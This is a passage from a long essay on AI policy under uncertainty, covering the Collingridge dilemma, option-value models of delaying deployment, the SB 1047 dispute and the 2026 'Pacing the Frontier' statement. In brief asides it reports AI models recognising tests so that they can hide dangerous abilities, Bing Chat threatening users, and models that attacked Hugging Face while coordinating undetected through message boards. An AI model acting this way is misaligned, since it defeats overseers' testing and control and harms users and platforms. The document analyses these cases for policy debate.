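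Collingridge gave up on prediction and advised people to make decisions they can easily correct. He called a decision corrigible if people can discover a mistake and undo its effects quickly and cheaply. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* describes his related advice, such as keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. For example, a country with hundreds of small power plants can abandon a bad design more cheaply than a country with three enormous ones.

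Croy objects that following this advice requires the predictions Collingridge had given up on. Watching for errors and staying able to correct them cost money, and a developer deciding how much to spend needs some idea of how common and how serious the errors will be. Nobody in 1908 could have budgeted for monitoring a kind of pollution that nobody expected. Croy argues that if people knew nothing, they would have no reason to prefer the corrigible path and might as well choose at random.

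Croy answers that knowledge comes in degrees. People in 1990 could forecast the effects of electric cars much better than people in 1908 could forecast the effects of cars in general, because they had eighty years of experience with roads and drivers. He therefore recommends that developers always pursue some corrigible designs, but he doesn't insist that every design be corrigible. For AI, this means that "keep it reversible" is useful advice only to somebody with a rough idea of which steps could go badly wrong.

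### The evidence dilemma

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem, the "evidence dilemma", in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, but researchers need much longer to collect evidence about their effects, and a major law usually takes years. Policymakers who act too early may lock in ineffective or even harmful rules, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed.

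Collingridge worried mostly about acting too late, but Bengio and colleagues give equal weight to the danger of acting too early. One of their examples shows how a sensible rule can become outdated. Some governments impose duties on developers who train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it use more computing power each time it answers, so a capable model may stay below the training threshold.

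Evidence about AI is scarce for several reasons, and time alone does not remove all of them. Another year helps researchers who are halfway through a long study of how chatbots affect schoolchildren, but not outsiders who need records that a company keeps private or who would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars to train a comparable model. Waiting may even make evidence harder to get if models get better at recognizing tests, since a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test can hide a dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

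### Delaying rules and delaying deployment

"We should wait until we know more" can be an argument for delaying either regulation or the technology. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and said that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science" (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 2025). A year earlier, more than 1,000 researchers and executives, including Yoshua Bengio and the economist Daron Acemoglu, had asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No noticeable pause followed, according to an article in Business and Finance.

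People who delay regulation expect to learn from the public's use of the technology, which makes sense if the harms are visible early enough for somebody to stop them. People who delay deployment expect to learn from research while the public goes without it, which makes sense if researchers can find the harms without large-scale use.

### The value of deciding later

An invented example shows how much depends on these expectations. A company has an AI system that is safe with probability 0.9 and harmful with probability 0.1. Deploying it is worth 100 if it is safe and −500 if it is harmful. Never deploying it is worth 0, and a year's delay subtracts 10.

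| Choice | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 | 40 |
| Wait a year, learn the truth, deploy only if safe | 0.9 × 100 − 10 | 80 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then deploy | 40 − 10 | 30 |
| Deploy now, and halt any harm at −50 | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 | 85 |

Waiting is worth 80 if the company learns the truth and 30 if it learns nothing. The company gains the extra 50 because it can decide after it has the answer, and economists call this gain option value. The probability of harm is 10% in every row, so two people who agree on that number can still disagree about whether to wait.

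Real research is rarely perfect. Let s be the chance that a year of study would reveal the harm if the system is harmful, and suppose that the study never gives a false alarm. Waiting is then worth

30 + 50 × s

This is more than 40 if s is above 20%. A fairly poor study can therefore justify a year's delay when the possible harm is much larger than the loss from waiting.

The company may also be unsure whether it could halt the harm after deployment. If h is the chance that it could, deploying now is worth

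40 + 45 × h

Deploying now is better than waiting for a perfect study only if h is above 8/9, or about 89%. If the study would find the harm only half the time, waiting is worth 55, and deploying now is better if h is above 1/3. The company has to compare how well it can study the system before deployment with how well it can recover after it. To recover, it must notice the harm, trace it to the system and still be able to turn the system off.

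Irving claims that the basic disputes will stay open until it is too late, which implies that s is close to zero, at least at the present speed of development. If the risk were 10%, the company would then do better to deploy now than to wait. But Irving puts the risk at about 50%, so deploying now would be worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 500 = −200, and not deploying would be better even if nobody ever learned anything. In this example, deploying on present evidence is worthwhile only if the risk is below one in six, so only then does the company need new knowledge to justify waiting.

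### Two economic models of learning about harm

Two papers by economists reach different conclusions about how fast society should adopt AI, mainly because they make different assumptions about where knowledge comes from.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) imagine an economy with many sectors, where each can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. A planner who wants the best result for society decides when each sector should switch.

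The planner learns simply because time passes. Let μ be the probability she currently gives to a disaster ever happening, and λ the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is coming. Each year without a disaster makes her more confident, and after t years

μ/(1 − μ) = (starting value of μ/(1 − μ)) × e^(−λt)

In the numerical example, μ starts at 20% and λ is 0.05, so a disaster that is coming would take twenty years to arrive on average. After twenty years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8%, and after forty to about 3%.

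A sector should switch once

gain from using the new technology now > μ × λ × η × L

Here η is the chance that the sector could not switch back after a disaster, and L is the total loss it would then suffer. If every sector could always switch back, η would be zero and each sector should switch as soon as the new technology was better. The case for delay in this model therefore depends entirely on irreversibility.

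Acemoglu and Lensman set η at one half and let the yearly damage range from one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, the planner takes about forty years to adopt the new one everywhere. If the new one grows by 3.8%, she takes almost sixty. A better technology can justify slower adoption because they assume that the damage grows with the technology's abilities. When the benefits are growing quickly, a short delay also gives up little compared with the benefits still to come. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth justifies faster adoption instead.

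The model concerns the adoption of a new technology rather than the pace of its development. In the model, the technology improves at the same rate however few sectors use it, as if developers kept building better systems while hospitals and banks held off. The model therefore gives a reason to keep AI out of risky uses for a time, but it does not show whether anyone should slow the development of frontier systems.

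Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, models learning by doing, in which people find out about a technology's harms by using it. He calls the learning in Acemoglu and Lensman's model "lab learning", because people there can find out about harms without using the technology. Gans's model has two periods, and in the first the planner chooses what share of the economy adopts AI. If AI is harmful, the chance that she finds out before the second period equals that share. If no one adopts AI, she learns nothing, as in the row worth 30 in the earlier table.

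Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 5. A planner who couldn't learn would adopt only if the probability of harm μ were below 1/5, or 20%. Suppose instead that full adoption reveals the truth, she can reverse it, and she values the second period at 0.9 of the first. Adopting everywhere is then worth

(1 − 5μ) + 0.9 × (1 − μ)

because she continues only if AI proves safe. This is positive when μ is below about 32%. At a probability of 25%, she should expect to lose in the first period and adopt anyway, because of what she will learn.

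Gans compares each case with one in which the planner cannot learn at all. An optimist here is a planner who would adopt AI even if she could learn nothing, and a pessimist is one who would not.

| Source of knowledge | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Use in the real world | More reason to adopt early | Optimists should slow down, and pessimists may have a reason to speed up |
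| Research in the lab | No change | Optimists should slow down, and pessimists should not change |

The two papers agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, learning gives an optimistic planner a reason for caution when adoption cannot be reversed. Acemoglu and Lensman also accept that people might learn about misuse from early use, and that this could justify trying the technology in a few sectors.

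The evidence about AI supports both assumptions, for different harms. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's paper, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. These models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models, so a company relying on those tests would not have noticed the problem.

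Nobody would want to wait for an attack to find out whether AI models help novices make biological weapons. Tests before release did not settle how large this danger was, but because they could not rule it out, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025. Gans's argument is mainly about more familiar harms, such as job losses, misinformation and threats to computer security. He notes that fears of catastrophe mostly concern a more general kind of AI than the systems he discusses.

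Some releases are also easier to reverse than others. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, but once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), nobody can recall the copies. Even a model that a company could withdraw may become hard to change. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small number of models support applications in healthcare, finance and education, and that repairing them after deployment disrupts those services. Collingridge described this kind of dependence in the case of cars.

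A small trial can combine some advantages of waiting and deploying. In the invented example, suppose the company releases the system to 5% of users for a year and learns from the trial whether it is harmful. If harm is proportional to the number of users, a harmful system does 25 in harm instead of 500, and the delay loses 9.5 in benefits because the other 95% of users have to wait. The trial is worth 90 − 2.5 − 9.5 = 78, almost as much as perfect lab research. But a system that can copy itself or spread dangerous knowledge might do its full damage from a small release, in which case the trial would be worth only about 30.

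### Making a technology safe before it exists

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has argued that engineers can't make a technology safe before it exists. In a 2024 post on X, he compared worrying about how to control superhuman AI with demanding in 1925 that engineers learn to control airliners carrying hundreds of people across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. He said nobody could have made such aircraft safe before the invention of the turbojet.

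The early history of jet travel partly supports him. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952, and two of them broke up in the air in early 1954. Investigators put the body of a Comet in a tank of water, raised and lowered the pressure inside to imitate thousands of flights, and found that the metal cracked. They could not have discovered this in 1925, because the test required an aircraft that did not yet exist. But it did not require passengers, so engineers could have done it before the Comet entered service. The manufacturer had tested part of the cabin, but an earlier test had strengthened the metal in that part, so the result was too reassuring.

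LeCun's argument therefore supports building a system before making detailed rules for it more than it supports releasing the system before testing it. It also assumes that there is a safe period between building a system and any harm it could do. An aircraft in a hangar can't hurt many people, and airlines could ground the remaining Comets. But a superintelligent system might be dangerous before its company released it, and Vinge's hard takeoff would leave people almost no time to study it.

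People can sometimes answer a safety question before a technology exists. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists calculated that the explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere. They had a good theory of the reactions involved, whereas AI researchers have no comparable theory of how superintelligent systems would behave. If LeCun is right that nobody can develop safety methods in advance, the first such system will be unsafe when its developers switch it on. His analogy is reassuring only if the damage that system can do is limited, as it was with early aircraft.

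### Evidence-based and evidence-seeking policy

Casper and colleagues quote a passage from *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024) in which the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and sixteen colleagues argue that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Bommasani's group wants researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with other tools. If a chatbot only repeats what a library book says about a poison, for instance, restricting the chatbot will prevent little harm. The group also wants a plan, drawn up in advance, that matches possible policies to different conditions in society.

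Casper and colleagues reply that a demand for evidence can prevent people from collecting it. Companies have much of the evidence and choose what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, so they find open insults in a model's answers more readily than subtle bias. Past success is also weak evidence against a future failure. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before the one that killed its crew. A government that acts only on the available evidence will therefore tend to overlook harms that companies conceal, that are hard to measure or that have no precedent.

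Casper and colleagues add that the tobacco industry also called for more evidence to delay regulation, but their main argument does not depend on anyone's motives. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing information.

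They propose fifteen objectives of this kind, including:

- Developers would register frontier systems with the government, even systems they do not plan to release.
- Independent assessors would examine frontier systems and report their methods and findings.
- Developers would document whether they have a procedure for shutting their systems down.
- Developers would promptly report serious incidents.
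- The law would protect employees who report violations.
- Courts could compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors.

The rule on shutdown procedures shows how mild these measures can be. A company without one would comply by saying so, though it might then struggle to explain to a court why its rivals had one. Casper and colleagues think this pressure is necessary because lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, where an opponent in a lawsuit could find them. Without a duty to keep records, a company that carefully looks for and records problems may be worse off in court than one that never looked.

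In the invented example, each increase of ten percentage points in the chance that a study finds the harm adds 5 to the value of waiting. The same increase in the chance of halting the harm after deployment adds 4.5 to the value of deploying now. Incident reports could improve the chance of halting the harm, so they are useful even to a government that has decided against any delay.

The line between process and substance is less clear in practice. If a government forbids a company to release a model until an assessor has finished, the rule delays deployment, and if a bad assessment blocks the release, the rule is substantive. Casper and colleagues answer the slippery-slope objection by saying that stricter rules would follow only if the evidence persuaded policymakers. They also call the burden of some unnecessary paperwork practically negligible compared with the risks. That is easier to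 accept for registration than for independent assessments, which could be expensive for a small company.

Bommasani and colleagues disagree with their critics, Casper and colleagues, less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both groups would allow a government to postpone a highly restrictive rule for lack of evidence. Bommasani and colleagues also call for registering models, testing them and reporting incidents, though Casper and colleagues complain that the proposal gives regulators no particular role in this work. The two groups mainly disagree about whether companies should be required to produce the evidence or only encouraged to. People who expect companies to disclose bad news voluntarily will see less need for a law requiring it.

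Casper and colleagues reviewed seven jurisdictions and found that, in February 2025, only the European Union had enacted a rule on reporting incidents, and none let courts compare companies' documents. Bengio and colleagues report that China, the European Union and the United States have since called for, and begun to introduce, measures to produce evidence faster, such as safety tests and incident reports. Bengio and colleagues also find little evidence so far about how well developers' safety practices work, partly because so few incidents are reported.

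## How appeals to unknowability work in public debate

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether such a model could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone create a new disease or shut down the electricity grid, and to take reasonable steps against any danger they found. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), the state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called these duties modest because the largest developers had already made similar promises to the White House. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Roll Call (2024) reported that its opponents included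 Google, the open-source organisation Mozilla and eight of California's Democrats in Congress.

### Missing evidence and SB 1047

One of those Democrats, Zoe Lofgren, was her party's senior member on the science committee of the House of Representatives. In a letter to Wiener dated 7 August 2024, she wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that developers did not yet have standard tests to confirm whether a model could cause critical harm (House Science Committee, 2024). She saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models had led to mass casualties or new weapons, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. She asked the legislature to put the bill aside for further study.

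Lofgren claimed that nobody had shown the danger yet, which is a much weaker claim than saying it was unknowable, and easier to defend. But one of her two points about evidence weakens the other. If reliable tests for dangerous abilities do not exist, the fact that nobody has found such abilities is weak evidence about whether models have them. She could fairly say that no model had caused a mass-casualty attack, since people would have noticed one. That is some reassurance about the models of 2024, but less about their successors, which were the bill's main focus.

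She also set a lower standard for predictions about the bill than for predictions about AI. She wrote that developers would naturally respond to the bill by no longer releasing open-source models, and that no entrepreneur would build a product on a system that its developer could switch off at any time. Her only evidence that companies might withhold models from California was Meta's decision not to release some models in Europe. Wiener answered that the shutdown rule applied only to copies in the developer's possession. He added that people had also predicted an exodus of companies when California passed its data privacy law, and it had not happened.

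Wiener's own case also relied on forecasts. He cited Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expected AI models to be able to create new pathogens soon, and he noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves identified such weapons as a potential threat. Lofgren wanted evidence of harm. Wiener offered evidence that AI models were becoming more capable, and expert opinion about where that would lead. Even if they had agreed on all the facts, they could still have disagreed about whether the evidence was sufficient.

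Wiener also wrote that insisting on completely clear standards would mean legislators "never enact any legislation at all". This goes too far, because he had just pointed out that a federal agency had published draft guidance, so clearer standards were coming. His better point was that the bill referred to outside standards, so its requirements could change as those standards improved.

Newsom's reasons differed from Lofgren's. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove equally or more dangerous. This is an appeal to unpredictability, since it relies on the claim that nobody can tell in advance which models will be dangerous. But it is a reason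 to pass a broader law, or to pass a narrow one and extend it later.

Newsom also wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, a forecast drawn from trends. Someone who thought AI was impossible to predict would not ask for one. After the veto, Wiener complained in a statement published by the California State Senate that Newsom had criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The two criticisms are consistent, because Newsom thought the bill was too strict about harmless uses of large models and ignored dangerous uses of small ones.

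Industry groups used stronger language. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), sent by an association of technology companies and its allies, called the harms the bill aimed to prevent "entirely theoretical" on the grounds that there were no real-world examples. "Theoretical" can mean that something has not happened or that it is only imaginary. A lack of examples supports only the first meaning, which also applied to the atomic bomb until 1945.

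### Casado's forecast from complexity

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was among the bill's most active opponents. After the veto, Casado (2024) argued in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* that governments should depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI". He pointed to two fears that had not come true. Critics had thought OpenAI's GPT-2 model too dangerous to release, but much more powerful models had since been in use for years with little effect on security. People had also expected faked videos to distort the 2024 presidential election, but he knew of no meaningful example.

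Two false alarms are a small sample, and Casado picked them after he knew how they had turned out. A fair count would also include warnings that came true and warnings that led people to take precautions. He also wrote that AI "appears to be tremendously safe", but he can't claim this with much confidence while saying that nobody yet understands the risk.

Casado explained the reasoning behind this view in *AI Safety Regulations*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Nathan Labenz. He thinks the world is "heavy-tailed", meaning that most of the different situations a system can face are rare. His example was a helpdesk program that answers 90% of requests. Most of the requests are for new passwords, and human staff still have to deal with half of the different kinds of problem. He expects AI to face the same difficulty everywhere. He said investors had put nearly $100 billion into self-driving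 cars over twenty years, and the cars still cost more to run than an ordinary taxi service. He also argued that no computer can simulate a chaotic system for long, which is why weather forecasts fail after about fifteen days.

Casado used this apparent appeal to unknowability to support a prediction. He expected steady progress with no sudden change because he thought the world was too complicated for AI systems to master, and he said that the past was probably the best guide to the future. Much like critics of the argument from pinball, Labenz replied that people don't simulate the world either, and that an AI system could be very powerful just by choosing better next steps than people do.

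Casado told Labenz that the early internet had given people much better reasons for fear than AI had. The Morris worm, a self-copying program, had already disabled many computers, while AI had produced nothing comparable. That was a reasonable point when he made it, but by September 2026, AI models had attacked the research platform Hugging Face. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*, OpenAI said that these models had coordinated undetected through message boards. The attack was not a mass-casualty event, and it does not show that SB 1047 was a good law. But an argument based on a lack of examples has to be reconsidered when one appears.

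### The 2026 call for pacing

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement. Its signatories included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. In numbered form, they argued:

1. The leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.
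2. It is "hard to predict exactly" how much this would speed up progress, but there is a real risk that systems will advance faster than people can understand or control them.
3. Society may therefore need a way to buy time.
4. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down together.
5. Therefore the US government should support an international effort to develop those tools.

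This argument depends little on not knowing how much automation would speed up progress. If the signatories knew that it would make progress exactly three times as fast, they would have the same reason to want the tools. Not knowing the amount mainly makes it harder to say when anyone should use the tools. The word "exactly" also limits the claim, leaving room for rough estimates such as METR's range for Anthropic.

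The conclusion is also modest, since the signatories asked for the means to slow down but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In a personal comment under the statement, Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, wrote that such measures would work only internationally and that "a bad implementation can make things worse". People who oppose a slowdown might also worry that governments will use the measures too readily once they exist. The statement does not answer that worry, because it does not say what would justify using them.

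Some of the comments rely on evidence more than on ignorance. The computer scientist Dawn Song co-wrote a 2024 paper with Bommasani and others calling for evidence-based AI policy, and she spoke alongside Casado at a conference that December. By July 2026 she was a vice-president at Meta and had signed the statement. She cited tests called CyberGym and ExploitGym, in which AI agents had found and exploited weaknesses in real software. Her signature is consistent with her earlier paper, since someone who asks for evidence before strong action can support more action once evidence arrives.

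Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, wrote that the speed of progress had surprised her every few months "no matter how often I update my predictions". Taken literally, this describes a forecaster who is always wrong in the same direction. Such a forecaster can correct the error by expecting faster progress than seems natural to her, so she doesn't need to conclude that progress is unpredictable. If she corrected it fully, progress would be slower than she expected about as often as it was faster.

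In a post on 6 September, which The Straits Times quotes from a Bloomberg report, Pachocki said he was concerned that "no one is prepared for the consequences" of a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies agreed on shared safety standards. People can be unprepared for something they can predict. Pachocki does predict that AI systems will soon improve themselves without human help, and his call for caution depends on that prediction.

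Six days later Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down. His main reason, quoted in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, is that if a slowdown gained a year or two before models reached critical abilities, and researchers used the time to make them safer, "we could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". He is predicting the effect of a policy, which depends on how quickly safety research produces results. He could be right or wrong about that whether or not anyone can foresee the rest of AI's future.

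### What the opponents of pacing said

Amodei's opponents answered him without claiming that the danger was unpredictable. President Trump said that slowing down would let China catch up. In remarks quoted by TechRadar, he said that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins". He blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI and dismissed the fears as being about things that "won't happen", which is a very confident forecast. His argument about China, like the similar ones Vinge made in 1993 and Cowen made in 2023, doesn't require any ignorance about where the technology leads.

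China's government questioned the motives behind the proposal. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. His response criticized how Amodei presented his case but did not address whether a slowdown would make anyone safer.

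John Strand, who owns an American computer security company, told TechRadar that a slowdown works only if each side believes the other will slow down too. He compared this to the nuclear arms race, in which the consequences eventually became serious enough for rival countries to start talking about limits. His doubt, like Cowen's, is about enforcement, so better forecasts of AI would not remove it, though a way to verify what the other side was doing might.

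The best-known statement by an investor against slowing down came from Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Casado's firm, in a 2023 manifesto. He too made a prediction, writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because AI could prevent deaths from causes such as car crashes and pandemics. Investors were also funding the development that worried Pachocki. The Straits Times reports that Recursive Superintelligence, a company trying to build AI that improves itself, raised $650 million, and that Inherent, a smaller company in the same field, raised $50 million. Yet Inherent's chief scientist, Edward Hughes, supported the July statement, writing that people need time to understand how society uses advanced AI.

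In the 2024 dispute, opponents of regulation mostly said that the evidence was missing. In the 2026 dispute, President Trump and Strand talked about competition, while supporters of pacing mentioned what they could not predict.

### What the appeal does for a speaker

Saying that nobody knows can decide a dispute by putting the burden of proof on one side without anyone mentioning it. Casado's rule would leave the law unchanged until researchers understand the marginal risk, so supporters of new rules lose if the research is never finished. Pachocki hopes that companies will slow down until they agree on safety standards, so developers lose if the standards are never agreed. Both men could say "we do not understand these systems well enough", and each would take it to mean that the other side has more work to do.

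The appeal also protects a speaker from being proved wrong, because nobody can check the statement that progress is hard to predict against events. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, published dates and later had to report that events had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. Speakers who want their views to be checkable can add a dated prediction. Casado came close to doing so when Labenz asked him about AI assistants in 2027. He guessed that they would get about 80% of the way to handling a task such as booking a trip, and that people would then start changing the environment to suit the assistants, as farmers plant strawberries in rows that machines can follow. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* could do the same by naming a rate of progress that would show that the danger was close.

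Admitting ignorance is often modest, but a speaker can do it and still make a bold claim about something else in the same paragraph. Lofgren was cautious about what AI might do but confident about what entrepreneurs would do. The signatories were cautious about how much automation would speed up research but confident that competition prevents companies from slowing down alone. Listeners who notice the caution may not think to ask for evidence for the confident claims.

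Appeals to unknowability may also change how people behave. In *The Singularity* (1999), the writer Stewart Brand noticed that people who expected Vinge's Singularity had begun to treat the future a few decades away as "not just unknown, but unknowable". Under such conditions, he wrote, "speed becomes glorified", and people who would once have seemed reckless seem decisive. One possible explanation is that when nobody can tell where a course of action leads, nobody can say it is the wrong one, so people judge those pursuing it by their speed.

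Brand offered no data, and the effect is not universal. In 2026, many people who thought an explosion of AI progress was near wanted to slow it down. Brand wanted this too, and hoped that people would avoid the Singularity, partly by warning about it early and building in "correctives". He also thought that rapid change would make the world understandable only to people close to the newest technology. If he was right, people who work at AI companies will be best placed to say what is predictable, and outsiders will find it hard to check their claims.

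### Tobacco, deep hype and speakers' interests

Casper and colleagues compare some arguments against AI regulation to older campaigns against rules on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and the climate. In those campaigns, they write, companies kept saying that nobody had enough evidence to act. They illustrate this with a quiz of three quotations with the subject removed. In one, from 1965, a cancer doctor tells Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In another, from 1990, the physicist Fred Singer calls the science of climate change "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The third comes from a letter that Lofgren and other members of Congress sent to Newsom about SB 1047.

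The resemblance is striking, but similar wording doesn't show that the arguments are equally bad, because anyone who honestly thinks the evidence is weak will say much the same thing. The quiz also uses only cases in which the warnings turned out to be right. In 1977 American regulators proposed banning the sweetener saccharin because it gave rats bladder cancer. Congress delayed the ban to allow more research, and scientists later found that the mechanism that causes the cancer in rats does not operate in humans. A quotation asking for more evidence about saccharin would have fitted into the quiz just as well.

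The evidence people had at the time matters more. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so most of the evidence the doctor was asking for existed. In 2024 no comparable body of research showed that AI models could cause mass casualties. Some leading AI companies had also publicly warned about the danger, whereas tobacco companies denied that smoking was dangerous. The comparison fits better when a company keeps evidence unpublished, as tobacco companies did.

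Casper and colleagues describe the supporters of evidence-based policy as a diverse group and warn against judging them by quotations taken out of context. But they criticize Bommasani's group for leaving out conflicts of interest. Five of its seventeen members had ties to companies that their paper did not mention. One was Meta's vice-president for AI research, and the other four had helped found AI or data companies. In October 2024 the group added a note that several members had unlisted affiliations, but it did not name the companies.

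In the theoretical study *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) makes a similar accusation against promoters of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do any intellectual task a human can. He argues that they benefit from uncertainty. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints its buyers, but he says "deep hype" lasts longer because promoters promise that the technology will transform civilization at some undefined time, which hardly anyone can check now. He lists nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain it. For example, nobody agrees on what AGI is, so almost any advance can count as a step towards it. Nobody knows when it will arrive, so promoters can call it close enough to need money today but distant enough that they don't have to deliver. In his view, warnings of extinction also help sustain the hype because they make the heads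 of AI companies look like responsible guardians of the future.

His account of vague definitions and moving dates is plausible, but his examples don't all support it. He cites Legg's 2011 forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and a more recent one in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, named 2030. A forecaster who wanted to avoid being checked would not have chosen dates so near. He draws on statements by industry leaders and has no data on what persuaded investors or governments. He also explains both optimistic promises and frightening warnings as ways of attracting money and power, so it is hard to think of anything the head of an AI company could say about the future that would count as evidence against his theory.

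An argument may be sound even if the speaker profits from it. Casado told an audience in December 2024, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias", and said that people like him should not lead the debate (Fortune, 2024). His admission has no bearing on whether GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. Anyone who ignored him because of his job would also have to ignore many supporters of pacing, since a rule that slows every developer might protect companies already ahead.

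A speaker's interests matter most when listeners can't check the claim themselves. Anybody could look for a real case in which AI had helped to cause mass casualties, so NetChoice's motives were not very important. Anthropic's motives matter more when it describes its unreleased models, because only Anthropic can easily say what they do. In his essay, Amodei offered a partial solution by promising to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company's systems. If the evaluators are free to publish what they find, the public won't have to rely as much on trust in the company.

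### What European experts expect

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, asked experts about the future of AI governance in Europe. They used a Policy Delphi, a multi-round survey that aims to bring out disagreements, whereas an ordinary Delphi aims for consensus. In spring 2024 they invited 203 people from universities, research institutes, companies and EU institutions. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 answered the second, making 29 different people in all.

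In the first round, 18 of the 22 participants thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up. Only two thought it likely that governments would severely restrict larger and more capable models in the next few years, although nearly half of those who answered considered such restrictions desirable. Most wanted strong international rules by the end of the decade, but only about a quarter expected them.

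These experts largely agreed that technology would change faster than the law, but they drew different conclusions. One wanted faster ways of making decisions, such as trial schemes in which companies test products under supervision. Another said that the claim that regulation always lags behind technology is old and not universally true, and that laws should set values for technology to follow. In the second round, the highest-rated way to keep European rules useful as AI changes was to have enough money and staff to enforce them. A definition of AI that does not depend on particular technologies was rated lower.

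The figures are only a rough guide to expert opinion. About one in nine of the people invited answered the first round, and people who already worry about slow regulation may have been more willing to take part. Only two of the 22 worked in industry. Ojanen and colleagues skipped the usual Delphi step of showing participants the full first-round results and asking them to reconsider, so the 18 out of 22 were giving their first opinions.

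The survey asked experts what they expected and wanted. It did not measure whether hearing that AI is unpredictable changes what the public wants governments to do. To find out, researchers could describe the same proposed law to several groups and tell only some of them that nobody can predict AI's effects. They would need to test both a law that adds a restriction and one that removes a restriction. Otherwise they could not tell whether the claim makes people more cautious about AI or only more attached to existing rules.
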